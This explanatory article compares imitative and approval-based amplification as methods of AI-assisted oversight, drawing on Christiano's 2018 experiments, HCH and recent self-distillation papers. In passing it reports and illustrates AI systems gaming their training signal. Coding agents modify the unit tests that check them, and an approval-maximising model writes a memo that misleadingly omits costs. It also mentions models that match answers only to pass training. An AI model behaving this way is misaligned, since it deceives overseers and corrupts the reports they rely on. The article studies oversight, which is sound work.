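# Imitative and arbitrary amplification: two ways to train AI systems with an AI-assisted overseer

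## The two schemes and the choice between them

Amplification is a way of training AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to demonstrate or grade. A human overseer works through such a task with the help of several copies of the model in training, and the model then learns from what the assisted overseer produces. Copies of the improved model give the overseer better help in the next round. While at OpenAI, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed this method as "iterated amplification" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The wider field is now called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the field's aim as using AI to "extend the reach of human judgement".

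A model can learn from the assisted overseer in two ways. In imitative amplification, the model learns to copy the assisted overseer's answers. In arbitrary amplification, the model can produce any kind of answer, and training favours the ones the assisted overseer scores highly.

### Tasks without a training signal

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. For the game of Go, a program can supply it by counting the score. For labelling photographs, a person can supply it. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks that fit neither case, which they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network, and designing a city's transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgements of two competing transit designs, but those judgements may be far from the best available. It could instead learn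 from how transit systems actually turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive.

Developers who face a task like this tend to settle for a proxy that is easy to measure and usually goes along with what they want. One example in the 2018 paper is using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. It already happens in practice, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) collects recent cases. Coding agents exploit or modify the unit tests that check their work when doing so earns reward. Models in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can exploit the learned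 verifiers that grade them. Reward hacking learned in production coding environments can also generalise to broader misalignment.

Training a model on hard tasks requires a training signal, and that signal has to stay reliable when the model is optimized against it. Amplification is a way to provide the signal. Whether it also helps prevent the model from gaming the signal depends a great deal on how the model learns from the overseer.

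### One round, on one example

Suppose the overseer is asked which of two transit designs is better. It has one copy of the model compare how useful the designs are, another compare their total costs, and another search each design for risks. The overseer then reads the three answers and makes a decision, which involves value judgements such as which risks are acceptable and how to weigh benefits against each other. These judgements are implicit in how the overseer combines the answers, rather than written down as a formula. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn them along with the skill.

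The process so far is amplification. The next step, *distillation*, trains the model to do alone and in one go what the overseer did slowly and with help. A single copy can then answer "which design is better?", so it can help the overseer with a bigger question, such as how a region should divide its transport budget. The finished model need not reproduce the tree of subquestions and may reach its answers in a quite different way.

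The splitting has to stop at some point. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of a given piece of the task and can do the smallest pieces unaided. In network security, one of the smallest pieces might be deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

On the 2018 argument, the help only has to be slightly useful. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from. The split can be inefficient, and the copies can work one after another. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the copies help at all. Christiano and colleagues defended it mostly by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, and left a convincing demonstration to future work. Eight years later,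 *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open question. It also points to a long line of research on how people use automated advice. A person who defers to the model when it is wrong, or ignores it when it is right, lowers the pair's performance, so assistance does not automatically improve an overseer.

### Copy the answer or maximise the score

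Evan Hubinger, at the time a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the two options side by side in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for a human who answers questions with access to a model *M*. In imitative amplification, *M* learns to imitate Amp(*M*). In *approval-based amplification*, *M* learns to maximise the approval of Amp(*M*). For a language model the two objectives come out roughly as

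$$\text{copy:}\quad \min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)}\left[-\log M(a \mid q)\right]$$

$$\text{score:}\quad \max_M \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}\left[S(q, y)\right]$$

where *q* is the question, *a* is the assisted overseer's answer, *y* is the model's own answer, and *S* is the score that the assisted overseer gives it. (In both cases the copies of *M* that help the overseer stay fixed while *M* takes a training step.) The thing to notice is where the answer comes from. In the copying objective the assisted overseer writes it. In the scoring objective the model does, and the overseer only reacts.

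Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 memos the assisted overseer might write on the transit question, 900 are sound but plain and would score 6 out of 10, and 99 are more careful and would score 8. The remaining memo accidentally leaves out the maintenance costs, and it would score 9 because it reads better without them and nobody notices the omission. A model that copies the overseer perfectly would write this misleading memo once in 1,000 times, while a model that maximises the score perfectly would write it every time, unless it found something that scores 10 and that no person would ever have written.

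Between those two extremes, processes vary in *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly they select outputs for a high score compared with sampling from ordinary behaviour. Drawing a single memo from the copying model applies no pressure. Drawing ten and keeping the one with the highest score produces the misleading memo about 1% of the time, and drawing 1,000 produces it about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can apply even more pressure, because its updates change which memos the model is likely to write.

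The example is a bit unfair to scoring. If the rare memo were brilliant instead of misleading, the copying model would miss the best answer 999 times in 1,000. The main attraction of training on a score is that it can find such answers. Hubinger appeals to the standard maxim that evaluating something is easier than producing it. If overseers can recognise good ideas that they would never have had themselves, training on approval can bring out arguments no human would have reached, but it can equally bring out arguments that only sound good. The developer quickly discovers a bad idea that fails as soon as someone tries it. But a bad transit plan would take years to fail, and until then training on approval would look better than it is.

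Christiano and colleagues used copying in their experiments but listed it among their simplifications. They suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the assisted overseer and then train the model to maximise it.

The choice of scheme also changes the helpers. One reason the 2018 paper gives for optimism is that copies of a model, unlike colleagues in an office, have no politics or conflicting incentives. That is easier to accept when the copies have learned to answer as the overseer would. If they have learned to win approval, the person scoring the answers depends on helpers that have also learned to win approval. In Hubinger's account, perfect copying leads to what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an unlimited tree of people consulting people, and the hope is that all the optimisation then comes from those people.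 Perfect approval training leads to a tree in which people alternate with approval-maximising models. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to produce a guarantee about the aims of such a tree. Judging by the numbers above, this is because the guarantee would have to cover every memo a maximiser could find, including ones nobody has thought of.

The two schemes overlap in at least one case. If overseers write down their own answer before scoring the model's answer purely by how close it comes to theirs, approval training becomes imitation. It is unclear whether people would really score that way with a persuasive answer in front of them.

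The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) resembles the copying scheme quite closely. A strong model answers a question and a weaker model criticises the answer. A frozen copy of the strong model then sees the critique and acts as the teacher. The student is the same strong model without the critique, and it learns to imitate the teacher. This is effectively amplification followed by distillation. But the student copies a model rather than a person, so Hubinger's hope that the optimisation comes from people does not apply.

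### Where "arbitrary amplification" comes from

Arbitrary amplification, unlike imitative amplification, is not an established term. It comes from a comment under Hubinger's *Agents vs. Predictors* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong about how to tell two kinds of AI model apart. The comment appears to be by the alignment researcher Jacob Pfau, because its writer claimed to have proposed an example that Hubinger had credited to someone else, and Hubinger then edited in Pfau's name.

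A *predictor* is a model whose outputs are well described as predictions of what some source of text or behaviour would produce next. For example, a network that has learned to predict grandmasters' moves will play to win, since grandmasters do, and it will also blunder where a grandmaster probably would. This simulated player is a *simulated agent*, a goal-directed character that the predictor produces because one fits the context. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned from reward for winning, so its training gave it no incentive to reproduce anybody's mistakes. It is a *trained agent*, meaning that reward for achieving results shaped its own policy (its rule for choosing what to do). An opponent who saw only one good move could not tell which of the two had played it.

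Hubinger suggests distinguishing predictors from agents by giving a model information about the source that a predictor would be predicting. For example, learning what most helpful AI systems tend to do should change the behavior of a predictor of helpful systems more than that of an agent trying to be helpful. The agent's behavior should also change somewhat, since what other helpful systems do is evidence about what helps. The test can therefore be used to compare how much several models resemble a predictor, but not to establish outright that a given model is one.

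Pfau, if the attribution is right, claims that instructions and examples in the prompt can limit and direct the kinds of optimisation a predictor uses, and that an agent fine-tuned for results is harder to constrain this way. The comment treats this as the key difference between agents and simulated agents, and extends it "to some extent" to "imitative amplification and arbitrary amplification". It does not define arbitrary amplification.

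The best clue to what Pfau meant by "arbitrary" is a few words earlier, where the comment mentions specification gaming alongside "doing arbitrary optimization". This suggests that the route to the score is arbitrary. From here on, "arbitrary amplification" means amplification that selects outputs by score, without requiring that a human-like process could have produced them. Pfau may have meant something looser, such as amplification with any distillation step, but that would make the contrast with imitation much less meaningful.

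The closest established term for the arbitrary scheme is approval-based amplification, which is its main form. The arbitrary scheme is slightly wider because the score need not be the overseer's direct approval. For example, a developer could first train a model to imitate the assisted overseer, then train a new model to maximise the score the first model gives it. The words "to some extent" also matter, because the people whose answers a model copies can themselves search for high-scoring answers.

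In the table, approval-based amplification stands in for the arbitrary scheme where the two could differ.

| | Imitative amplification | Arbitrary amplification |
|---|---|---|
| **Training signal** | How closely the model's answer matches the assisted overseer's answer | The assisted overseer's score for whatever the model produces |
| **Source of optimisation** | The people whose answers the model copies | Selection for a high score during training, as well as the people |
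| **Ideal end point** | HCH, a tree of people consulting people | A tree of people alternating with approval-maximising models |
| **Main risk** | The tree of people cannot solve the task, or follows a bad policy | The model games the score with answers that only look good |

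## How to run imitative amplification

Imitative amplification is mostly ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from pairs of questions and answers. The answers come from an unusual source, Amp(*M*), which is the human working with the model's help. Amp(*M*) gets better as the model does.

Amp(*M*) takes in a question *q* and gives back an answer *a*. The human reads *q* and asks a subquestion *q*₁, which a copy of *M* answers. The human reads that answer, asks *q*₂, and carries on like this for *k* subquestions before writing *a*:

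$$q \;\to\; q_1,\; a_1 = M(q_1) \;\to\; \dots \;\to\; q_k,\; a_k = M(q_k) \;\to\; a$$

Each copy of *M* answers directly, without consulting anyone, so a single use of Amp(*M*) involves one person and one layer of help. Repeating the process adds depth because *M* has already learned from earlier, weaker versions of Amp(*M*).

### The training loop

No person could answer as many questions as a model needs to learn from. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, *H′*, to predict what the human does, and used it to produce the training data. Their implementation runs four processes at the same time:

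1. Draw a question, have the human answer it with *M*'s help, and store the transcript with every subquestion and subanswer.
2. Train *H′* on the transcripts to predict the human's next move, whether that is a subquestion or the final answer.
3. Draw many more questions, answer them with *H′* in the human's place and *M* still helping, and keep each question with its final answer.
4. Train *M* on those pairs.

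The pairs in step 4 leave out the subquestions, so *M* has to learn to reach the answer directly. *H′* only has to learn how the human splits a question and combines the subanswers, which it can do from far fewer examples than learning the whole task would take.

At the start, *M* answers at random, so its help is useless. But the human can answer a few easy questions alone, and *M* learns to copy those answers. Once *M* answers easy questions reliably, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and *M* learns to copy those answers too. The answers *M* is trained to copy keep changing as it improves, which could make training unstable. To stabilize it, Christiano and colleagues used an average of *M* over roughly the last 1,000 training batches as the helper, instead of the newest version.

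Hubinger adds a safety check to the loop. Whenever the developer changes the target model, Amp(*M*) inspects *M* for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using adversarial attacks and tools for examining the network's internals.

### Following 64 slips of paper

One of the 2018 tasks makes the loop easy to follow. Suppose there are 64 numbered lockers, each containing a slip with a locker number on it, and every number appears on exactly one slip. This arrangement is called a permutation, written σ. The slip in locker *x* gives σ(*x*). If you go to that locker, read its slip, and continue until you have read 64 slips, the last one gives the 64th power, σ⁶⁴(*x*).

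Someone who wants to know where they would end up from locker 5 could open 64 lockers in a row. With a helper that can do 32 steps at once, they need only two questions. They ask where 32 steps from locker 5 would take them. If the answer is locker 17, they ask where 32 steps from locker 17 would take them, and that is the final answer. In symbols,

$$\sigma^{64}(x) = \sigma^{32}\big(\sigma^{32}(x)\big)$$

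The helper can learn the 32nd power the same way, from two uses of the 16th, and so on down to opening a single locker.

| Round | What the human asks for | What *M* can do afterwards | Lookups if written out in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step, twice | 2nd power | 2 |
| 2 | 2nd power, twice | 4th power | 4 |
| 3 | 4th power, twice | 8th power | 8 |
| 4 | 8th power, twice | 16th power | 16 |
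| 5 | 16th power, twice | 32nd power | 32 |
| 6 | 32nd power, twice | 64th power | 64 |

Each round doubles the highest power *M* can compute, so six rounds are enough to reach the 64th. The full tree of questions for the 64th power has 64 lookups at the bottom and 63 splits above them, but nobody goes through the full tree during training. To produce an answer, the human splits one question once and *M* answers the two subquestions.

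The human also does the same thing in every round, which is to halve the number of steps, ask, and ask again from wherever the first answer led. That is why *H′* can learn from so few transcripts. (Odd powers need one extra lookup.)

The table simplifies the experiment, which used powers from 2 to 63. The rounds also overlapped, so *M* was still improving on small powers when it started on large ones. Amp(*M*) was slightly less accurate on each level than *M* was on the level below, because each of its answers depended on several of *M*'s answers all being right.

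### Choosing questions, subquestions and human time

The training questions have to include the subquestions as well as the questions the developer cares about. If someone trained the locker model only on 64th powers, the human would ask it for 32nd powers and never get a sensible reply. The proportions matter too. If powers were drawn evenly from 2 to 63, about half of the training questions would be about the 32nd power or higher, and only 3% would be about the 2nd and 3rd powers, which are needed to work out all the others. Christiano and colleagues instead picked one of five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) with equal probability, and then a power within it.

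This is harder for the transit question from the previous section, because nobody can list in advance what an overseer will want to know about a transit design. An obvious approach is to add the recorded subquestions to the pool of training questions. The 2018 experiments did not have to deal with this problem, and Christiano and colleagues leave it to whoever designs the system.

The next choice is *k*, the number of subquestions. A human who can ask more subquestions can attempt harder questions in a single round, but each subanswer takes computation and may be wrong. The 2018 runs kept *k* fixed for each task and called *M* and *H′* between 3 and 10 times per answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, describes a more flexible rule. The human has a limited number of calls, decides how many each subquestion may use, and gets back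 any that go unused. This is mainly useful when helpers can ask their own subquestions, because the tree of subquestions could otherwise grow without limit.

Some questions come with more material than one person can read, such as a hundred-page design document, so the human has to split the question without having read everything. Ought's solution is pointers, which let the human pass the document to a helper without opening it, or open only the part that matters. In the 2018 experiments, the human's stand-in never saw the whole context either, but *M* did. Training was about ten times faster when *M* processed each context once and then answered many questions about it.

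The real human has to keep recording transcripts throughout training, because *H′* must predict how the human reacts to *M*'s subanswers, which change as *M* trains. If the human only records transcripts at the start, when *M* produces gibberish, the transcripts give no evidence about what the human would do with a good answer.

Hubinger also suggests saving human time by letting *M* stand in for the human on a fixed share of questions, or more often when *M* is confident. Hubinger regards this as effectively the same procedure. That seems right as long as confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Where *M* is confidently wrong, it would train on its own mistakes without a human checking them.

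### Where the loop would end up

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that after each round the new model answers exactly as Amp(*M*) did with the old one. The first model answers as the human would alone. The second answers as a human would who can consult such a model, and the third adds another level. After *n* rounds the model reproduces a tree of people *n* levels deep. The process stops changing anything when

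$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$$

This is a *fixed point*, a model that the loop maps onto itself. The copying objective from the previous section leads to the same place, because for any question *q* it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)}\left[-\log M(a \mid q)\right] \;=\; \text{entropy of } \mathrm{Amp}(M) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Amp}(M) \,\|\, M\big)$$

The entropy measures how much the assisted human's answers vary. *M* cannot change the entropy during a training step because the helpers stay fixed. The second part, the *KL divergence*, measures in nats how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when the two are the same, so *M* does best by matching Amp(*M*) exactly, including how often the human gives each answer.

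*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes this fixed point, called HCH, through a man named Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. He is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Readers of the post asked how the chain ends. Every branch stops somewhere if Hugh answers the questions he can and otherwise asks only smaller ones. If he passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work. When every branch stops, there is just one fixed point, because the questions Hugh can answer alone have the same answers whatever the machine does. Those answers settle the questions one level up, and so on to the top. But when Hugh merely relays a question, the equation only requires the machine's answer to equal itself, so any answer satisfies it.

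One reader worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that circular questions allow a class of solutions, and would not rely on a method to find the good one by itself.

It can be useful for the human to ask *M* the same question the human is trying to answer. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2018 for the task of finding the first step on the shortest path between two points. Their stand-in for the human asks *M* for that first step, compares the reply with a second candidate, which is sometimes just a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. Without this comparison, nothing would move *M*'s answer away from its first random guess.

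According to Hubinger, *M* reaches HCH only with infinite training data, model size and training time. The data would have to cover every possible question, and the model would have to do in one step what an entire tree of people did. In practice, a developer can build a predictor that guesses what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. This is easier than predicting HCH directly, but paulfchristiano expects such a predictor to make worse predictions in general. Whether HCH itself would be safe is a separate question.

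It is also unclear how capable a tree of people would be. One reader proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and can ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. The tree has plenty of labour, so the disagreement is about whether a hard idea can be divided into pieces that newcomers can each work out in a day.

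### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-coded program in place of the human. The table shows how many times they had to query the program.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of a permutation | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Evaluating a variable defined from other variables | Look up the definition, then evaluate its two inputs | 6,000 |
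| Finding the label of a group of connected points | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path through a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Adding up a function over a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification used no such labels and learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. If a person needed 15 minutes for each query or label, 24,000 queries would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years, and ten million labels would take 2.5 million hours.

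Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer takes several calls to *M* and *H′*, but *M* trains on that answer about ten times before it is discarded, so producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. Both methods relied on a curriculum, which started with problems of size 8 and grew to size 64 as the model became accurate enough.

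The experiments showed that a model can start with random answers and learn to answer difficult questions without any outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split real problems. In the experiments, a program always split the question sensibly, and the simplest questions, such as what is in a particular locker, always received a correct answer. An overseer assessing a transit plan can't rely on sensible splits or on correct answers to the simplest questions.

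### Self-distillation

The closest current practice is *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has more information or more computation. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the copy a worked solution. The student has only the problem and writes out an answer. At each token (a word or part of a word), the teacher, which is the same model with the solution in its prompt, works out which tokens it would have considered likely next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

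$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid q)}\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D\big(M_0(\cdot \mid q, s, y_{<n}) \,\|\, M(\cdot \mid q, y_{<n})\big)$$

Here *s* is the worked solution, *y* is the student's answer, *y*₍<n₎ is the part of *y* before token *n*, *D* is a divergence such as KL, and *M*₀ is the model before training. The worked solution replaces the human and the helpers.

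The student writes the text it learns from, unlike in the 2018 loop. This is still imitation, because the student learns to match what the teacher would have written next, and nobody scores the finished answer. This lets the teacher correct the student in the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, this method raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 from 61.8% to 64.8% at its best checkpoint. The 1.7-billion-parameter version improved from 37.1% to 43.4%.

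*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) gave the teacher a procedure as well, which brings it closer to Amp(*M*). For mathematics, one call to the model turns a reference solution into a short plan, and the teacher solves the problem using that plan. To classify legal cases, the model drafts a label, looks up past cases that support or challenge it, and then decides. Before training, the procedure raised Qwen3-8B's score on the legal task from 55.3 to 60.2. After training, the model scored 69.5 without the procedure and 68.4 with it.

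The student had also trained on 10,000 examples with the help of past cases whose correct labels were known, so its apparent improvement over its own amplified version did not come from organising its own knowledge better.

Both of these methods keep the teacher's weights fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) updates the teacher too. After every training step, the new model becomes both the next student and the next teacher. The teacher's only advantage is access to the first 512 tokens of a reference solution.

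As a second training signal, the model rewrites its own answers more briefly and trains on the rewrites that a program accepts as correct and shorter. Selecting by result is not pure imitation, but it adds little accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model, which averages 65.8% without it and 66.0% with it.

The average score of Qwen3-14B on four sets of competition problems rose from 21.4% to 42.6% after 20 steps and 66.4% after 30, then fell slightly to 65.2% after 50. Repetition seems to matter a lot, since the 8-billion-parameter model, trained by copying alone, reached 65.8% with an updated teacher and 48.0% with a frozen one.

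These gains are less impressive than they look. Yin and colleagues measured them with Qwen3's "thinking" mode switched off, so the untrained model gave fairly short answers. With thinking switched on, the untrained 8-billion model scored 62.1%, and its answers were about as long as the trained model's. The training seems mostly to have restored an ability the model already had in thinking mode. The 14-billion model's answers also became more than four times longer by step 30. A smaller gain on Google's Gemma-4-12B, from 56.2% to 63.6%, is harder to explain this way, since its answers hardly changed in length.

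The loop does not imitate any human behaviour, because the student copies a model and, according to Zhao, Xie and colleagues, a more powerful language model wrote the reasoning in the dataset of reference solutions. The loop has its own fixed point, a model that answers the same way with or without the hint. A model that ignores the hint is already at that point, however bad its answers are, much like Hugh relaying every question.

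Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested whether the extra information has any effect. They repeated the frozen-teacher method on Qwen3-8B, sometimes removing the worked solution and sometimes replacing it with the solution to a different problem. With the student's thinking mode off, the untrained model scored 19.3%.

| What the teacher has | Teacher's thinking mode on | Teacher's thinking mode off |
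|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The improvement came from imitating a teacher in thinking mode, and giving the teacher the right solution helped no more than giving it a wrong one. Adhinarta and colleagues also retested a related method on programming problems, in which the teacher is given a successful attempt and any error messages. The original evaluation had reused the training problems. On new problems, the method lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.5 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7. The researchers did not test the recursive method.

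Anyone running amplification could use this control. If the human does just as well with answers to someone else's subquestions, the helpers are contributing nothing, and any improvement in *M* has another cause.

A model may also be too small to learn everything its amplified version can do. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, arranged 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree, with some calls proposing solutions and others combining them. The tree solved 43.6% of a set of competition problems. After they trained the same model on the tree's transcripts, its score without the tree levelled off at about 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

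They also prove that the gap is unavoidable for some problems. A program that repeatedly asks a model whether two points in a network are directly connected can work out whether any route leads from one point to another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for networks of every size, even if it first writes out a short chain of reasoning. The 2018 shortest-path task is closely related to this problem, but its networks had at most 64 points.

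In amplification, the student is the same size as its helpers because they are all the same model. A developer who hits this limit could start a later round with a larger model, or let *M* write out more reasoning before it answers. Writing out more reasoning closed the gap in an arithmetic test by Gai and colleagues. Unlike the student in their set-up, *M* learns one level of the tree at a time instead of the whole search at once. That may make learning easier, but it will not help if *M* is too small to represent the final answers.

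## Does copying people limit optimisation?

If these practical limits disappeared and *M* copied the assisted human perfectly on every question, it would give only answers that a person with the same help would have given. How reassuring that is depends on how people use the help.

### What a perfect copy would guarantee

Hubinger judges a training objective partly by its *outer alignment*. If a model really were trying to optimise this objective, would anyone like the result? Hubinger calls a narrower version of the idea *outer aligned at optimum*. It concerns only the models that reach the lowest possible loss, where the loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. An objective with loss *L* passes if

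$$\text{every } M^* \text{ that minimises } L \text{ is trying to do what its developers want}$$

The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes. HCH, the tree of people consulting people, will get some questions wrong, but Hubinger still counts it as aligned.

Some of Hubinger's readers pointed out a problem with the definition. Two models can give identical answers while one of them also hacks the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models are optimal, so no objective can meet the definition. Hubinger replies that a model's output should include every channel through which it affects the world. This fixes the definition, but a real imitation loss compares only text, so the developer has to check the other channels in some other way.

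No real model reaches the optimum, but Hubinger thinks the optimum matters because of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once someone optimises it hard enough. An objective that works with today's models may fail when better training methods optimise it harder. If the optimum is safe, optimising harder is less likely to cause such a failure. In the memo example, extra training only brings a copying model closer to the assisted human's own rate of misleading memos.

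Goodhart's law has four commonly distinguished forms, and Hubinger's guarantee covers them unequally.

| Form | How the measure fails | If the objective is aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal | It tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extreme values | Almost impossible, because the most extreme value is a safe one |
| Causal | It goes together with the goal, but raising it does nothing for the goal | Almost impossible, because a perfect result does achieve the goal |
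| Regressional | It equals the goal plus some error, and picking the highest value also picks a large error | Absent at the optimum, possible before it |
| Adversarial | An agent with other aims arranges to do well on it | Absent at the optimum, possible before it |

With imitation, regressional and adversarial failures would both be problems of imperfect copying. In a regressional failure, the model would have learned a proxy for the human's answers. In an adversarial failure, it would match the answers only to get through training.

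### Why a tree of people might be safe

Hubinger can apply this test to imitation because people can describe its optimum. Nobody has a comparable description of the optimum of approval training. Imitation's tree contains only humans, whom the developer chooses and instructs, so Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation will come from them and none from "memetic selection", in which ideas spread because they are catchy. Whether that happens depends on who the people are and what policy they follow.

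Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another reason to want exact copies in a critique of Christiano's approach, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. A developer can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. Training on a test score selects for solving the cube but does not constrain what else the program does. An exact copy of a person avoids this problem because its outputs have only the properties that the person's outputs would have. Christiano agreed, but did not think perfect imitation was plausible and did not plan to rely on it.

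Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An earlier theorem, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), makes part of this argument precise. It concerns an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often.

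The theorem only helps if the demonstrator is unlikely to do anything dangerous. In amplification, the demonstrator is a person with many helpers, and there is little historical evidence of how such a person would behave. One critic of the 2025 paper argued similarly that people have had no opportunity to seize total control, so their past behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with one.

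A copying model might also learn optimal planning instead of human planning, because "achieve the goal" is a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve the goal as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the model must fit all of its training data. Human planning, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", is nothing like a plan that uses every available resource. That seems right for a person working alone, but a person with 1,000 tireless helpers has much less reason to be lazy.

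Plain imitation limits how well an agent can perform. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepts that an agent that imitates aligned humans well enough should itself be aligned, but notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies. When imitators do outperform people, it is mostly by being faster and more consistent. Amplification tries to raise the limit by giving the person being copied helpers to improve their performance. One obvious way for a person with helpers to improve is to try many answers and keep the best.

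### When the person searches

The alignment researcher William Saunders made this objection in 2019. Nothing in imitative amplification stops the human from using the helpers to look through every possible answer *y* to a question *q* and return

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; S(q, y)$$

where *S* is the assisted overseer's score, as before. This is exactly the answer that perfect approval training would find. A perfect copy of this human would return it too, so with unlimited computation the two schemes end in the same place. The loss is still a pure imitation loss, and the unrestricted optimisation now comes from a person, just as Hubinger wanted.

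Even a limited search can cause trouble. Suppose the overseer has *M* write ten transit memos, scores them, and submits the best one. *M* then learns to write, in one attempt, the kind of memo the overseer selected from ten. In the next round the overseer draws ten memos from the new *M*, which is like choosing from 100 of the original memos. If one original memo in 1,000 is misleading and scores highest, as in the invented example earlier, misleading memos quickly become more common over successive rounds.

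| Round | Equivalent number of original memos | Chance of submitting the misleading memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Nobody in this example ever compares more than ten memos. (The table assumes that the scoring stays the same. Better helpers might notice the missing maintenance costs by round three, and the search would then favour whichever flaw they still miss.)

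The 2018 shortest-path task already included a small version of this, because the program standing in for the human kept whichever of two candidate steps looked better. The permutation task didn't need this kind of selection.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about amplification, questioned why imitation would involve searching for the highest-scoring answer. If the assisted human limits their search because a wider one might be unsafe, imitation should reproduce the limited search. Another reader agreed, and thought that even the scheme Saunders called imitation was really reinforcement learning. Hubinger also puts Saunders's version in the approval-based category. Saunders answered that he was describing a human who is free to do anything, and that the human has this freedom unless someone takes it away.

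Wei Dai also thinks a search by a person is likely to be safer than a search by a training algorithm. The person knows what the question is about and why it needs a search. They can decide how many candidates to look at and avoid generating ones that might exploit a flaw in the scoring. For example, an overseer who knows that reviewers tend to overlook running costs could require every memo to include them before comparing any scores. A training algorithm searches blindly, under limits that its designer fixed in advance for every situation.

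This advantage is real, but it depends on the overseer knowing where the scoring is weak. The misleading memo got through because nobody noticed what was missing. Saunders answered that people could be told to search only a little, but that this might be hard to do without making the system much less capable. Someone would also have to work out what a "safe limited search" is, which neither of them specified.

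Christiano thinks that searching over many actions for the one that scores best is a good algorithm, and that a competitive system has to be able to use it. Amplification also amplifies whatever optimisation the individual humans do. He therefore expects that developers will have to fix the weaknesses in the overseer's judgement whichever scheme they choose.

Saunders still prefers imitation wherever people can split a problem and solve it without searching, and would use approval only where they can't. He suspects that there are many problems people can't solve this way. One is finding better ways to split problems than people already use.

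### Programs that nobody in the tree understands

Hubinger's main defence of HCH is that it is "just a bunch of humans", who can follow instructions not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can carry out any program, one small step at a time. If each person in the tree carries out one step, reading a symbol and writing another, the tree can run a program that none of them understands, which might be a powerful optimiser with its own aims.

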